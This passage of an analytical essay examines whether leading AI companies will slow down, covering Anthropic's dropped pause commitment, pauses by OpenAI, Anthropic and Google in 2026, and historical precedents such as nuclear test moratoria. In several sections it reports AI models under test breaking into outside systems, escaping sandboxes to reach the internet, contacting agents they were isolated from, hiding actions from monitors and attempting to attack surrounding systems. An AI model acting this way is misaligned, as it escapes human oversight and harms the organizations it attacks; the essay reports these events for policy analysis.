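They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and they don't expect the same reaction if the company admits to high risk in a report. This worries them less than it worries others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also suggest promises the company could have kept, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. And they say that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

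### The people who had relied on it

Some of the angriest replies came from people who had never expected the promise to hold. Mowshowitz collected many of them in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his Substack, thezvi, and added his own. He thinks that since Anthropic wasn't going to keep its commitments, it was right to admit the change openly and in advance. He also thinks Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, and should bear the consequences even if breaking them was the right decision.

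Karnofsky complained that people treated the old policy as sacred. Mowshowitz replies that this attitude enforced the policy, because people would get angry if Anthropic broke its commitments. In the numerical example, the 25 points represent that anger. If a company can avoid the outcry by calling its commitments a living document, the 25 points disappear and the company again prefers not to stop.

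Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, so much depends on what its staff told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure their models against state-backed hackers.

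Habryka also quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, pointed to the sentence in bold type on the second page, and called such criticism lazy. After the change, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz doesn't find this convincing, and it does seem a strange way to defend a commitment, since no one can tell when the company will stop if it can move the line when it gets there.

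Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong figure, says that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him he could worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When that commitment no longer held, he says, they told him to rely on the scaling policy, which later no longer held either.

These recollections come from people who were already critical of Anthropic, but people on Anthropic's side confirm much of what they say. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression that the company had made commitments it could not back out of, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Thomas says that the company, much of the 2023 text and many employees, including him, presented the commitments as far more binding than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. He recalls that the policy played some part in recruitment, though he thinks the talk about not pushing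 the frontier mattered more. Nobody has shown how many people took a job or withheld criticism because of the promise, and Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples.

Habryka thinks the old policy was obviously unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. His complaint is that senior employees had gained a great deal from the policy, because it gave them social license to work at Anthropic and got people to stop pressuring them. This is almost exactly the objection that a plan to slow down later gives a license to race now, since the employees benefited from the promise to stop when they made it and never had to keep it.

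Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, objected to Anthropic's reasoning on the grounds that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavorable. A company that promises to pause alone unless doing so looks unwise is only predicting what it will think later.

One commenter compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. Once the enemy has launched its missiles, retaliating helps nobody. A country threatens to retaliate in order to prevent the launch, and the threat works only if the enemy believes it. Similarly, if rivals had believed Anthropic's commitment, they might have matched it, and Anthropic might never have faced having to pause alone. On this view, Karnofsky asks the wrong question when he considers whether a lone pause at the threshold would do any good.

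The comparison only works if rivals would have responded to Anthropic's promise by slowing down themselves. Karnofsky doesn't believe they would have, because he thinks some companies not far behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. We can't know who is right, because Anthropic's promise was never firm enough to test how rivals would respond. By Williams and Freund's count, eleven other companies did adopt frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which shows that rivals will copy a policy but not that they would copy a pause that required sacrifice.

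Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had not trusted the policy. He said that, as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to do something safe and expensive later always break the promise. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had promised an ethics board. Google then let him down over the board. Yudkowsky said this before several companies delayed models or training later in 2026. Still, he and others had predicted years earlier that competition would weaken the commitments, and in this case they were right.

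Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at substantial cost to itself.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made an older and more dramatic promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

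To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to drop out of the race, which Anthropic has never committed to do. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to building AGI. It could keep racing indefinitely, without openly breaking its word, by never judging that a rival qualified.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause. It has not announced that any project meets the conditions, and through 2026 it kept competing with Anthropic, the rival with the most obvious claim to meet them. Even if OpenAI does consider itself bound, the promise has had no visible effect on how it competes. Keeping this promise would require a greater sacrifice than keeping any other discussed here, and it is also the easiest to avoid.

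### How Anthropic would find out

In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, Amodei promised that the company would stop if it ever came to think that AI can't be built safely. He attached no condition about competitors. Taken literally, the promise is stronger than anything in version 3.0, because Anthropic would have to stop even if rivals then got ahead.

Amodei's current commitment also has a much higher trigger than Anthropic's in 2023, which was to pause if a particular model was too dangerous for the safeguards the company had ready. He now commits to stop only if the company stops believing that anyone can develop AI safely. A model could fail every safety test without changing that belief, since the next model might pass.

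Mowshowitz replied on thezvi that he saw no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of why Amodei thinks that, if it can't, he would figure that out and then stop. Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt both its ability to recognize that AI can't be built safely and its ability to stop.

Amodei's general view of AI risk makes the discovery harder. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. There is a lot of truth in this, but somebody who holds this view can explain almost any failure as a sign that people chose badly and should choose better next time. It is therefore hard to see which failure would convince him that safe AI was impossible. And if Karnofsky is right about the gray zone, the company may have to decide while the evidence still fits either answer. Chris Painter of METR has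 a related worry about version 3.0. He told *Time* that without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise slowly and no single moment would set off an alarm.

Outsiders could help Anthropic assess its risks. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who are supposed to have access like an employee's, although Mowshowitz says the labs haven't given evaluators everything they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. But under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment and plans are adequate. Their decision also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

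Amodei founded Anthropic on the belief that its work can be made safe, and he is the person who would have to conclude that it can't. His promise to stop would be easier to believe if he named in advance some results that would change his mind. Anthropic at least tried to do this in its 2023 policy, which was bad in many ways.

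## What AI companies did in 2026 when they slowed down

Some leading AI companies paused training or held back models in the second half of 2026, although critics of the lead-then-slow plan often say that such companies never stop. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had been about to release. Anthropic paused some training in the summer and postponed its next model in November. Google at first let only some customers use a new model. Several of these decisions followed incidents that came to light in July, in which AI models under test broke into other organizations' computer systems.

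The plan requires the leading company to stop making its models more capable, but a company can announce a pause while doing much less. It can stop one stage of training and continue the rest, or finish a model and not sell it.

### OpenAI's first pause

Before its pauses became news, OpenAI had already suspended access to a model that some of its staff were trying out. The model was trained to work alone for long stretches, and it had failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI described the suspension on July 20 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and said it had used the failures to write new tests.

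The Hugging Face attack led to a much larger stop. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and went through the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

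OpenAI announced all this on August 18, apparently after the two weeks were over, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to check whether the new safeguards worked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, while the company still held back some smaller experiments.

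OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It did give a figure for its added monitoring, which uses automated detectors to watch every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported the figure in its headline, but the 20 percent applies only to the computing power that runs the monitored models. For every hundred chips running these models, OpenAI needs about twenty more to monitor them. Unlike a two-week pause, this extra use of computing power continues for as long as the monitoring does.

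The monitoring also allows many small pauses. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it calls for a pause while staff are still unsure whether there was a breach.

The pause seems to have held up some safety research as well. In August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, though OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Much of the time OpenAI lost on capabilities went into stronger containment for its models, which was urgent but is different from alignment research.

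### What Anthropic was doing meanwhile

On August 14, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said the disagreement might put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities got ahead of safety.

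Anthropic's own pause became public about two weeks later. The company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. It also reports that product teams stopped developing new features, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back to its old job.

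Those criteria are the best feature of this pause, although Anthropic set them itself. A team that has to meet a standard before restarting may need longer than planned, whereas a company that simply stops for two weeks can start again whether or not it has fixed anything.

Given the dates, Anthropic's pause was probably under way when the company said its most capable models wouldn't need one. The two statements may be consistent, since Anthropic paused only some of its training. But anyone who followed the news in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down alone, and a pause can't ease the pressure on rivals if they don't know about it.

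### OpenAI stops again

OpenAI's new defenses soon failed. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and again paused training of its most capable models.

This second pause ended on October 1, after 11 days, so it must have begun around September 20. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models that day. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its own defenses. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated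 from.

The exercise somewhat reassured OpenAI, which said it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could easily take while hiding their actions from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws, reported them to the makers of the software and resumed.

Still, the exercise doesn't reflect well on OpenAI's judgment in August. The company restarted its largest run on August 28 because it thought its new security requirements were in place. About three weeks later a model got out, and the company's own agents then found several more ways out. OpenAI hasn't said that the September model came from the restarted run, and no security team finds every hole, but the company was wrong when it decided for itself that it was ready.

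Outsiders also learned late that the second pause was over. OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but disclosed it on October 23, a 22-day delay that was twice as long as the pause itself, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

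### Models held back from release

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework, and it slowed the model's development and release. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was acting on a test result.

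On September 1, after 25 days, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough to release it. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

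These are real improvements if the tests are reliable. The model still failed to refuse about one in twelve trick requests, though OpenAI's other filters may catch some of those. The company that built Astra also set the threshold, ran these tests and decided that the results were good enough.

OpenAI went further on September 28, during the second training pause, when it halted the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so the improvement in one version evidently didn't carry over to the next.

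OpenAI stayed in the market after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. By the time Google published scores for its own new model later in the autumn, it could compare that model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

Google took a milder step when it introduced Gemini 4 Argon around October 1, as OpenAI was resuming training. It restricted who could use the model at first, as Business Today reported that month in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Companies can stage releases for commercial and technical reasons as well as for safety, so Argon is weak evidence of restraint. Google later planned to offer a cyber version of another Gemini 4 model only to vetted defenders, which looks more like a deliberate precaution.

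Holding back a release protects the public from customers who would misuse a model. It protects much less against a misaligned model inside the company, where staff can still run it and use it to help build the next one. The models that caused the summer's incidents got out during tests and training. A pause in training is therefore much better evidence for the lead-then-slow plan than a delayed release.

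### Anthropic postpones its next model

Anthropic came closer than any other company in 2026 to the slowdown the plan calls for. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's September pause, which followed a model's escape.

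Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is using the time. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had built highly restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It was also cleaning up its training data and environments. Before using any significant new training method, it would check whether the method made models less safe or harder to monitor.

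Some of this work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The company's most valuable property is its model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), so it would want to protect them from theft anyway. But moving senior people off pretraining is a sacrifice for a company that competes on the quality of its models.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He's right by that measure, since a six-week delay would use up about a third of company A's four-month lead in the earlier example.

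The actual loss is less than six weeks, however. A Russian report, Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale work is continuing and will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

A few weeks before the announcement, METR, which Anthropic had invited to look at its data and interview staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This makes the delay look like a larger sacrifice, because six weeks of progress at the end of 2026 is worth about twelve weeks at the older pace. But it also means the delay does less to limit Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic lost six weeks out of a year, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

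Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay may not have caused the rise, since the price had already been recovering from a fall the week before. Investors' reaction is good news for anyone who hopes companies can afford to slow down, but it also means we can't learn much from this delay about what Anthropic would do if slowing down did it serious financial harm.

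Amodei also announced a small experiment in slowing recursive self-improvement. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Staff can use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as Anthropic clears it for internal use. Amodei said the wait might get longer, and he wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

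The two-week wait lets safety researchers use the best model first. Capabilities researchers can keep working with the previous model, so they lose only what the new one would have added. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, its capabilities researchers would be using the second-best model for about 15 percent of the year.

### Google releases Gemini 4 Neon

During Anthropic's delay, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* noted that Neon replaced Argon, which Google had released carefully in October.

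Google's Gemini 4 Neon did well in independent tests. It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. On the Vals Index, another combined measure, it scored 70.9 percent, against 70.1 for Opus 5.5 and 66.1 for Sol. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reported these results, along with two coding tests on which Opus 5.5 scored higher, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* placed the model third overall on the Artificial Analysis index, behind larger and slower models. Artificial Analysis described Neon's gain over Google's larger model, Carbon, as small.

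Google must have trained most or all of Neon before Amodei announced the delay, so its release doesn't show that Google sped up to take advantage. The delay also didn't cause Opus 5.5 to fall behind, since Anthropic had already finished that model. No one will be able to see how far the six weeks set Anthropic back until the postponed model comes out, in 2027 at the earliest. But only two points separate Neon, Google's mid-sized model, from Opus 5.5, so Anthropic can't count on having much of a lead to give up.

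### Sorting the delays

| Company and date | What it stopped | What continued | Length | Reaction or precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July 20 | Internal access to a long-running model | Work on new tests and alignment | Not stated | Reaction to failures in use |
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reaction |
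| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models, new product features | Other training, security work | Several weeks | Reaction |
| OpenAI, August 7 to September 1 | Parts of Astra's development and release | Some Astra training and evaluations | 25 days | Precaution |
| OpenAI, about September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Agents' tests of its defenses | 11 days | Reaction |
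| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models | Not stated | Precaution |
| Google, about October 1 | Wide release of Gemini 4 Argon | Access for selected users | Replaced within about seven weeks | Probably precaution |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale work | At least six weeks | Precaution |
| Anthropic, future models | Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Safety and security work, research with older models | 14 days per model | Precaution |

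The companies' training pauses lasted weeks, and none reached three months. Most were reactions to something that had already gone wrong. When companies acted as a precaution, they mostly held back releases, which lost them sales but left them with the new model. The main exception was Anthropic's winter delay, when the company stopped work on a new model before anything had gone wrong with it.

### How much restraint is this?

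A defender of the plan can fairly say that the cynics were wrong. Leading companies gave up time that they were competing for, though no law required it, and did so while preparing to sell shares or just after selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic dropped its formal commitment to pause in February but still delayed a model in November. It had also held back the first Claude in 2022, a decision that TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says likely cost it billions.

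The defender can add that short stops should be expected under the plan for now, since a sensible leader saves most of its lead for later. On this view, the 2026 delays are practice, and companies that have learned to move engineers, secure their clusters and restart under stricter rules will find a longer stop easier.

Critics answer each of these points. A company whose models break into other people's computers has to respond, whatever it believes about human extinction, so the reactive pauses are weak evidence of how it would treat a danger that hadn't hurt anybody yet. Each company decided for itself when it was ready to resume, and OpenAI misjudged this at least once. None of them waited for its rivals to stop as well. Axios wrote in September that "neither is stopping," referring to OpenAI and Anthropic.

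Practice at slowing down could also teach companies a bad habit. Each pause ended with the company going back to building more capable models, and OpenAI reached the highest cyber threshold in its own framework and decided within a month that it could release the model. People inside such a company may learn to expect a few weeks of hard work and then a launch whenever a model crosses a threshold. Releasing Astra may have been the right decision, but it would be bad to bring that expectation to a model that shouldn't exist yet.

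So leaders do sometimes stop. The more important question for the plan is whether a leader will stop for months when the danger is uncertain, a rival is about to pass it and the safety work isn't finished, which critics doubt. Nobody faced that choice in 2026. A six-week pause on one stage of one model probably isn't long and costly enough to make Mowshowitz admit he was wrong about Anthropic.

Anthropic may face a harder version of the choice soon. Amodei said the delay would continue past January if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety, and in early December nobody outside the company could know whether it would. Ending the delay on schedule wouldn't prove that it was insincere, since the safety work may be finished by then. But if Anthropic extends the delay while Google and OpenAI keep releasing models, that will be better evidence for the plan than anything a company did in 2026.

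## Whether leaders in earlier technologies stopped

Critics who say that leaders rarely stop are usually thinking of technologies older than AI, above all nuclear weapons. Defenders can point to times when powerful people did hold a technology back. A good test of the lead-then-slow plan would be a case where a leader had said beforehand that they would stop. The test would look at whether they did and what their rivals did.

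### The bomb Germany wasn't building

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at the project's Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, writes in *Rotblat Account* that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up on a bomb, so Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

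According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. Those who stayed tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists wanted to put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, had no moral scruples about the work. He was writing forty years later about people he disagreed with, so he may have misjudged how common each reason was. But nobody running the project had promised to stop if Germany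 dropped out of the race, and most of the scientists who had joined because of Germany found another reason to continue.

Rotblat's departure also had little chance of persuading anyone, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he not discuss his reasons. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In 1946 it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. This is the closest historical match to the national version of the plan, in which a country uses its lead to get others to accept common rules. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, and the United States kept making bombs.

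In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York notes that most atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to take four or five years to build an atomic bomb, and they took four years and six weeks. Nearly everyone in the US government was surprised anyway, because they had forgotten the estimate, had never heard it, or thought the Soviets too backward.

### The hydrogen bomb

A few weeks after the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to rush to develop a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon would use an ordinary atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort, even though it gave one a better than even chance of success within five years.

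Six of the eight members present wanted the country to promise unconditionally not to build the weapon. They argued that building it wouldn't deter the Soviets from doing the same, and that America's stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if they did. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought other countries could probably detect any test, so the pledge might work without inspectors. The whole committee still wanted more and better atomic bombs, so it was advising the leading country to stay ahead with the weapons it had and refuse to build the next one.

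Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, had already called for an intensive effort as "the way to stay ahead." President Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. When they nodded, he said the United States had no choice. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, tells the story in The New York Review of Books and says the meeting lasted seven minutes. According to Oxford University Press, Truman had decided before the meeting began.

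Truman promised to stop eventually. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that work on the bomb would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved." His government would decide what counted as satisfactory, and no plan ever met that standard. OpenAI's promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI has the same weakness, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough.

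The Soviets started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman decided to pursue one. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, a Soviet physicist suggested in September 1945 that atomic bombs could be used to start fusion. Later, the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied such elaborate information that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American program, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. They set up a second team of theorists, which included Andrei Sakharov. But York says the American work had never had a very high priority before 1950. So the Soviets sped up partly to match an effort that the Americans weren't yet making, which shows that rivals can speed up out of fear even when the leader is going slowly, if it does so in secret.

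### What waiting would have cost

York had directed one of the two American laboratories that designed hydrogen bombs, so he had no obvious motive to say the country could have done without them for a while. In 1975 he compared what happened with what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored his restraint.

The United States tested a ten-megaton device, equal to ten million tons of TNT, in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, but it was probably weaker than the largest American bomb that used no fusion. The Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

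In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet dates stay the same and the Americans start a crash program only after the Soviet test of August 1953. They have better computers than in 1950 and the results of some small fusion experiments, so York expected them to succeed between September 1955 and April 1956, which is between two months before the Soviets and five months after. He thought such a gap meant little, because building up a useful number of bombs takes years after the first test, and the United States had more factories and a large stock of atomic bombs.

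The 1952 test showed the Soviets that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to it. Without the test, York thought, they would most probably have taken some years longer to develop that design, until 1957 or 1958, and the Americans would still have developed it first.

York believed that waiting also offered a chance of avoiding the weapon altogether, because Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who soon came to power, were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance at much less than even but thought it was worth a small risk.

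This is good evidence that a leader can sometimes wait safely, though York, unlike Truman, knew how long the Soviets had taken. York's argument also depends on the Americans noticing the Soviet test and being able to catch up quickly. Bundy found the argument persuasive technically but not politically, because a president who had held back would have suffered terrible political damage at home if the Soviets had then seemed to make a breakthrough.

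Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given but should have been given a third, a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Without a large test, nobody could be sure that a design worked, and foreign governments could detect such a test from outside the country. Fermi and Rabi had come close to proposing such a ban, but there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate. The Soviets might have refused, and Bundy found no sign that they hesitated over their own program.

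### Almost three years without tests

The American and Soviet governments eventually stopped testing nuclear weapons for a while. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced a halt. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviets held off too. The suspension would start on October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. Some of his scientific advisers liked the idea partly because it would freeze America's lead in warhead design.

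Both sides then hurried to run as many tests as they could before the deadline. The United States carried out about three dozen tests in Nevada in seven weeks. The Soviets resumed testing and continued into the first days of November. Critics fear that a promise to stop later would lead to the same kind of rush.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviets announced that they would resume, and they exploded a bomb within days. In October they set off the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. They could hardly have prepared these tests in a few days, so they must have been getting ready during the moratorium. The Americans resumed underground tests about two weeks after the Soviets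 resumed testing. In 1963 the three countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they continued underground.

Eisenhower promised to stop testing nuclear weapons, and he kept his promise for far longer than any AI company paused in 2026. But the moratorium covered only tests. Designers kept working, factories kept making bombs, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between the end of 1958 and the end of 1961. An AI company does something similar when it pauses one stage of training but continues the rest of its research.

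### Giving up germ weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The United States had one of the world's most advanced programs and hadn't promised to give it up. Nixon ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defense, without waiting for other countries to do the same. He was willing to let rivals get ahead, so this amounted to dropping out of the race.

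He wasn't giving up much. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and generals had little use for germs, which act slowly and drift with the wind. Continued American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so in this case being ahead was partly a danger to the leader.

An international convention banned biological weapons in 1972 but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built up a program that employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its own offensive program. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives the Soviet program as his best example of a government secretly doing something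 widely considered unethical.

The rival did roughly what people who warn against stopping alone would predict. But the United States could still deter a germ attack with its other weapons, so it probably lost little security by stopping. An AI company that drops out has no equivalent way to protect itself from what its rivals build.

### The DNA experiments that waited

By the early 1970s biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a leader in the field, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments, including some that would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met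 at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the paused experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk.

As far as anyone knows, other laboratories complied. The biologists who stopped were at the front of their field, and they did so before anybody had been hurt and while the danger was still uncertain. Critics doubt that AI companies would do the same, but the biologists' example shows that leaders can stop.

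Stopping was much easier for the biologists, however. Their pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. Their main rivals also waited, and many of them depended on the same public funders. Hardly anyone was making money from the work yet. Genentech, one of the first companies to sell its results, was not founded until 1976.

| Case | Was the actor ahead? | Had it promised to stop? | Did it stop? | What did rivals do? |
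|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Yes | No | No, but Rotblat left | Germany had given up, and the Soviets had a bomb by 1949 |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | In atomic bombs, yes | Only once it was satisfied with international control | No | The Soviets were already working on one |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Probably | Yes, about two months before | Yes, for almost three years | The Soviets stopped too, then resumed first |
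| Biological weapons, 1969 | Probably | No | Yes | The Soviets secretly expanded their program |
| Some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Yes | No | Yes, for about seven months | Other laboratories complied |

### Valuable technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, thinks people are wrong to treat slowing down a technology as radical and unheard-of. She lists many technologies that she guesses are valuable but that have been drastically slowed by safety or ethical worries, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human cloning. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

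Grace's best example for a supposed race between countries is human genetic modification. It might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any countries pursue it, and as far as she knows no explicit agreement stops them. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes, the authorities there imprisoned him. Grace also disputes that AI fits the usual model of an arms race.

She thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, even when nobody is trying to slow a technology down. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans each year.

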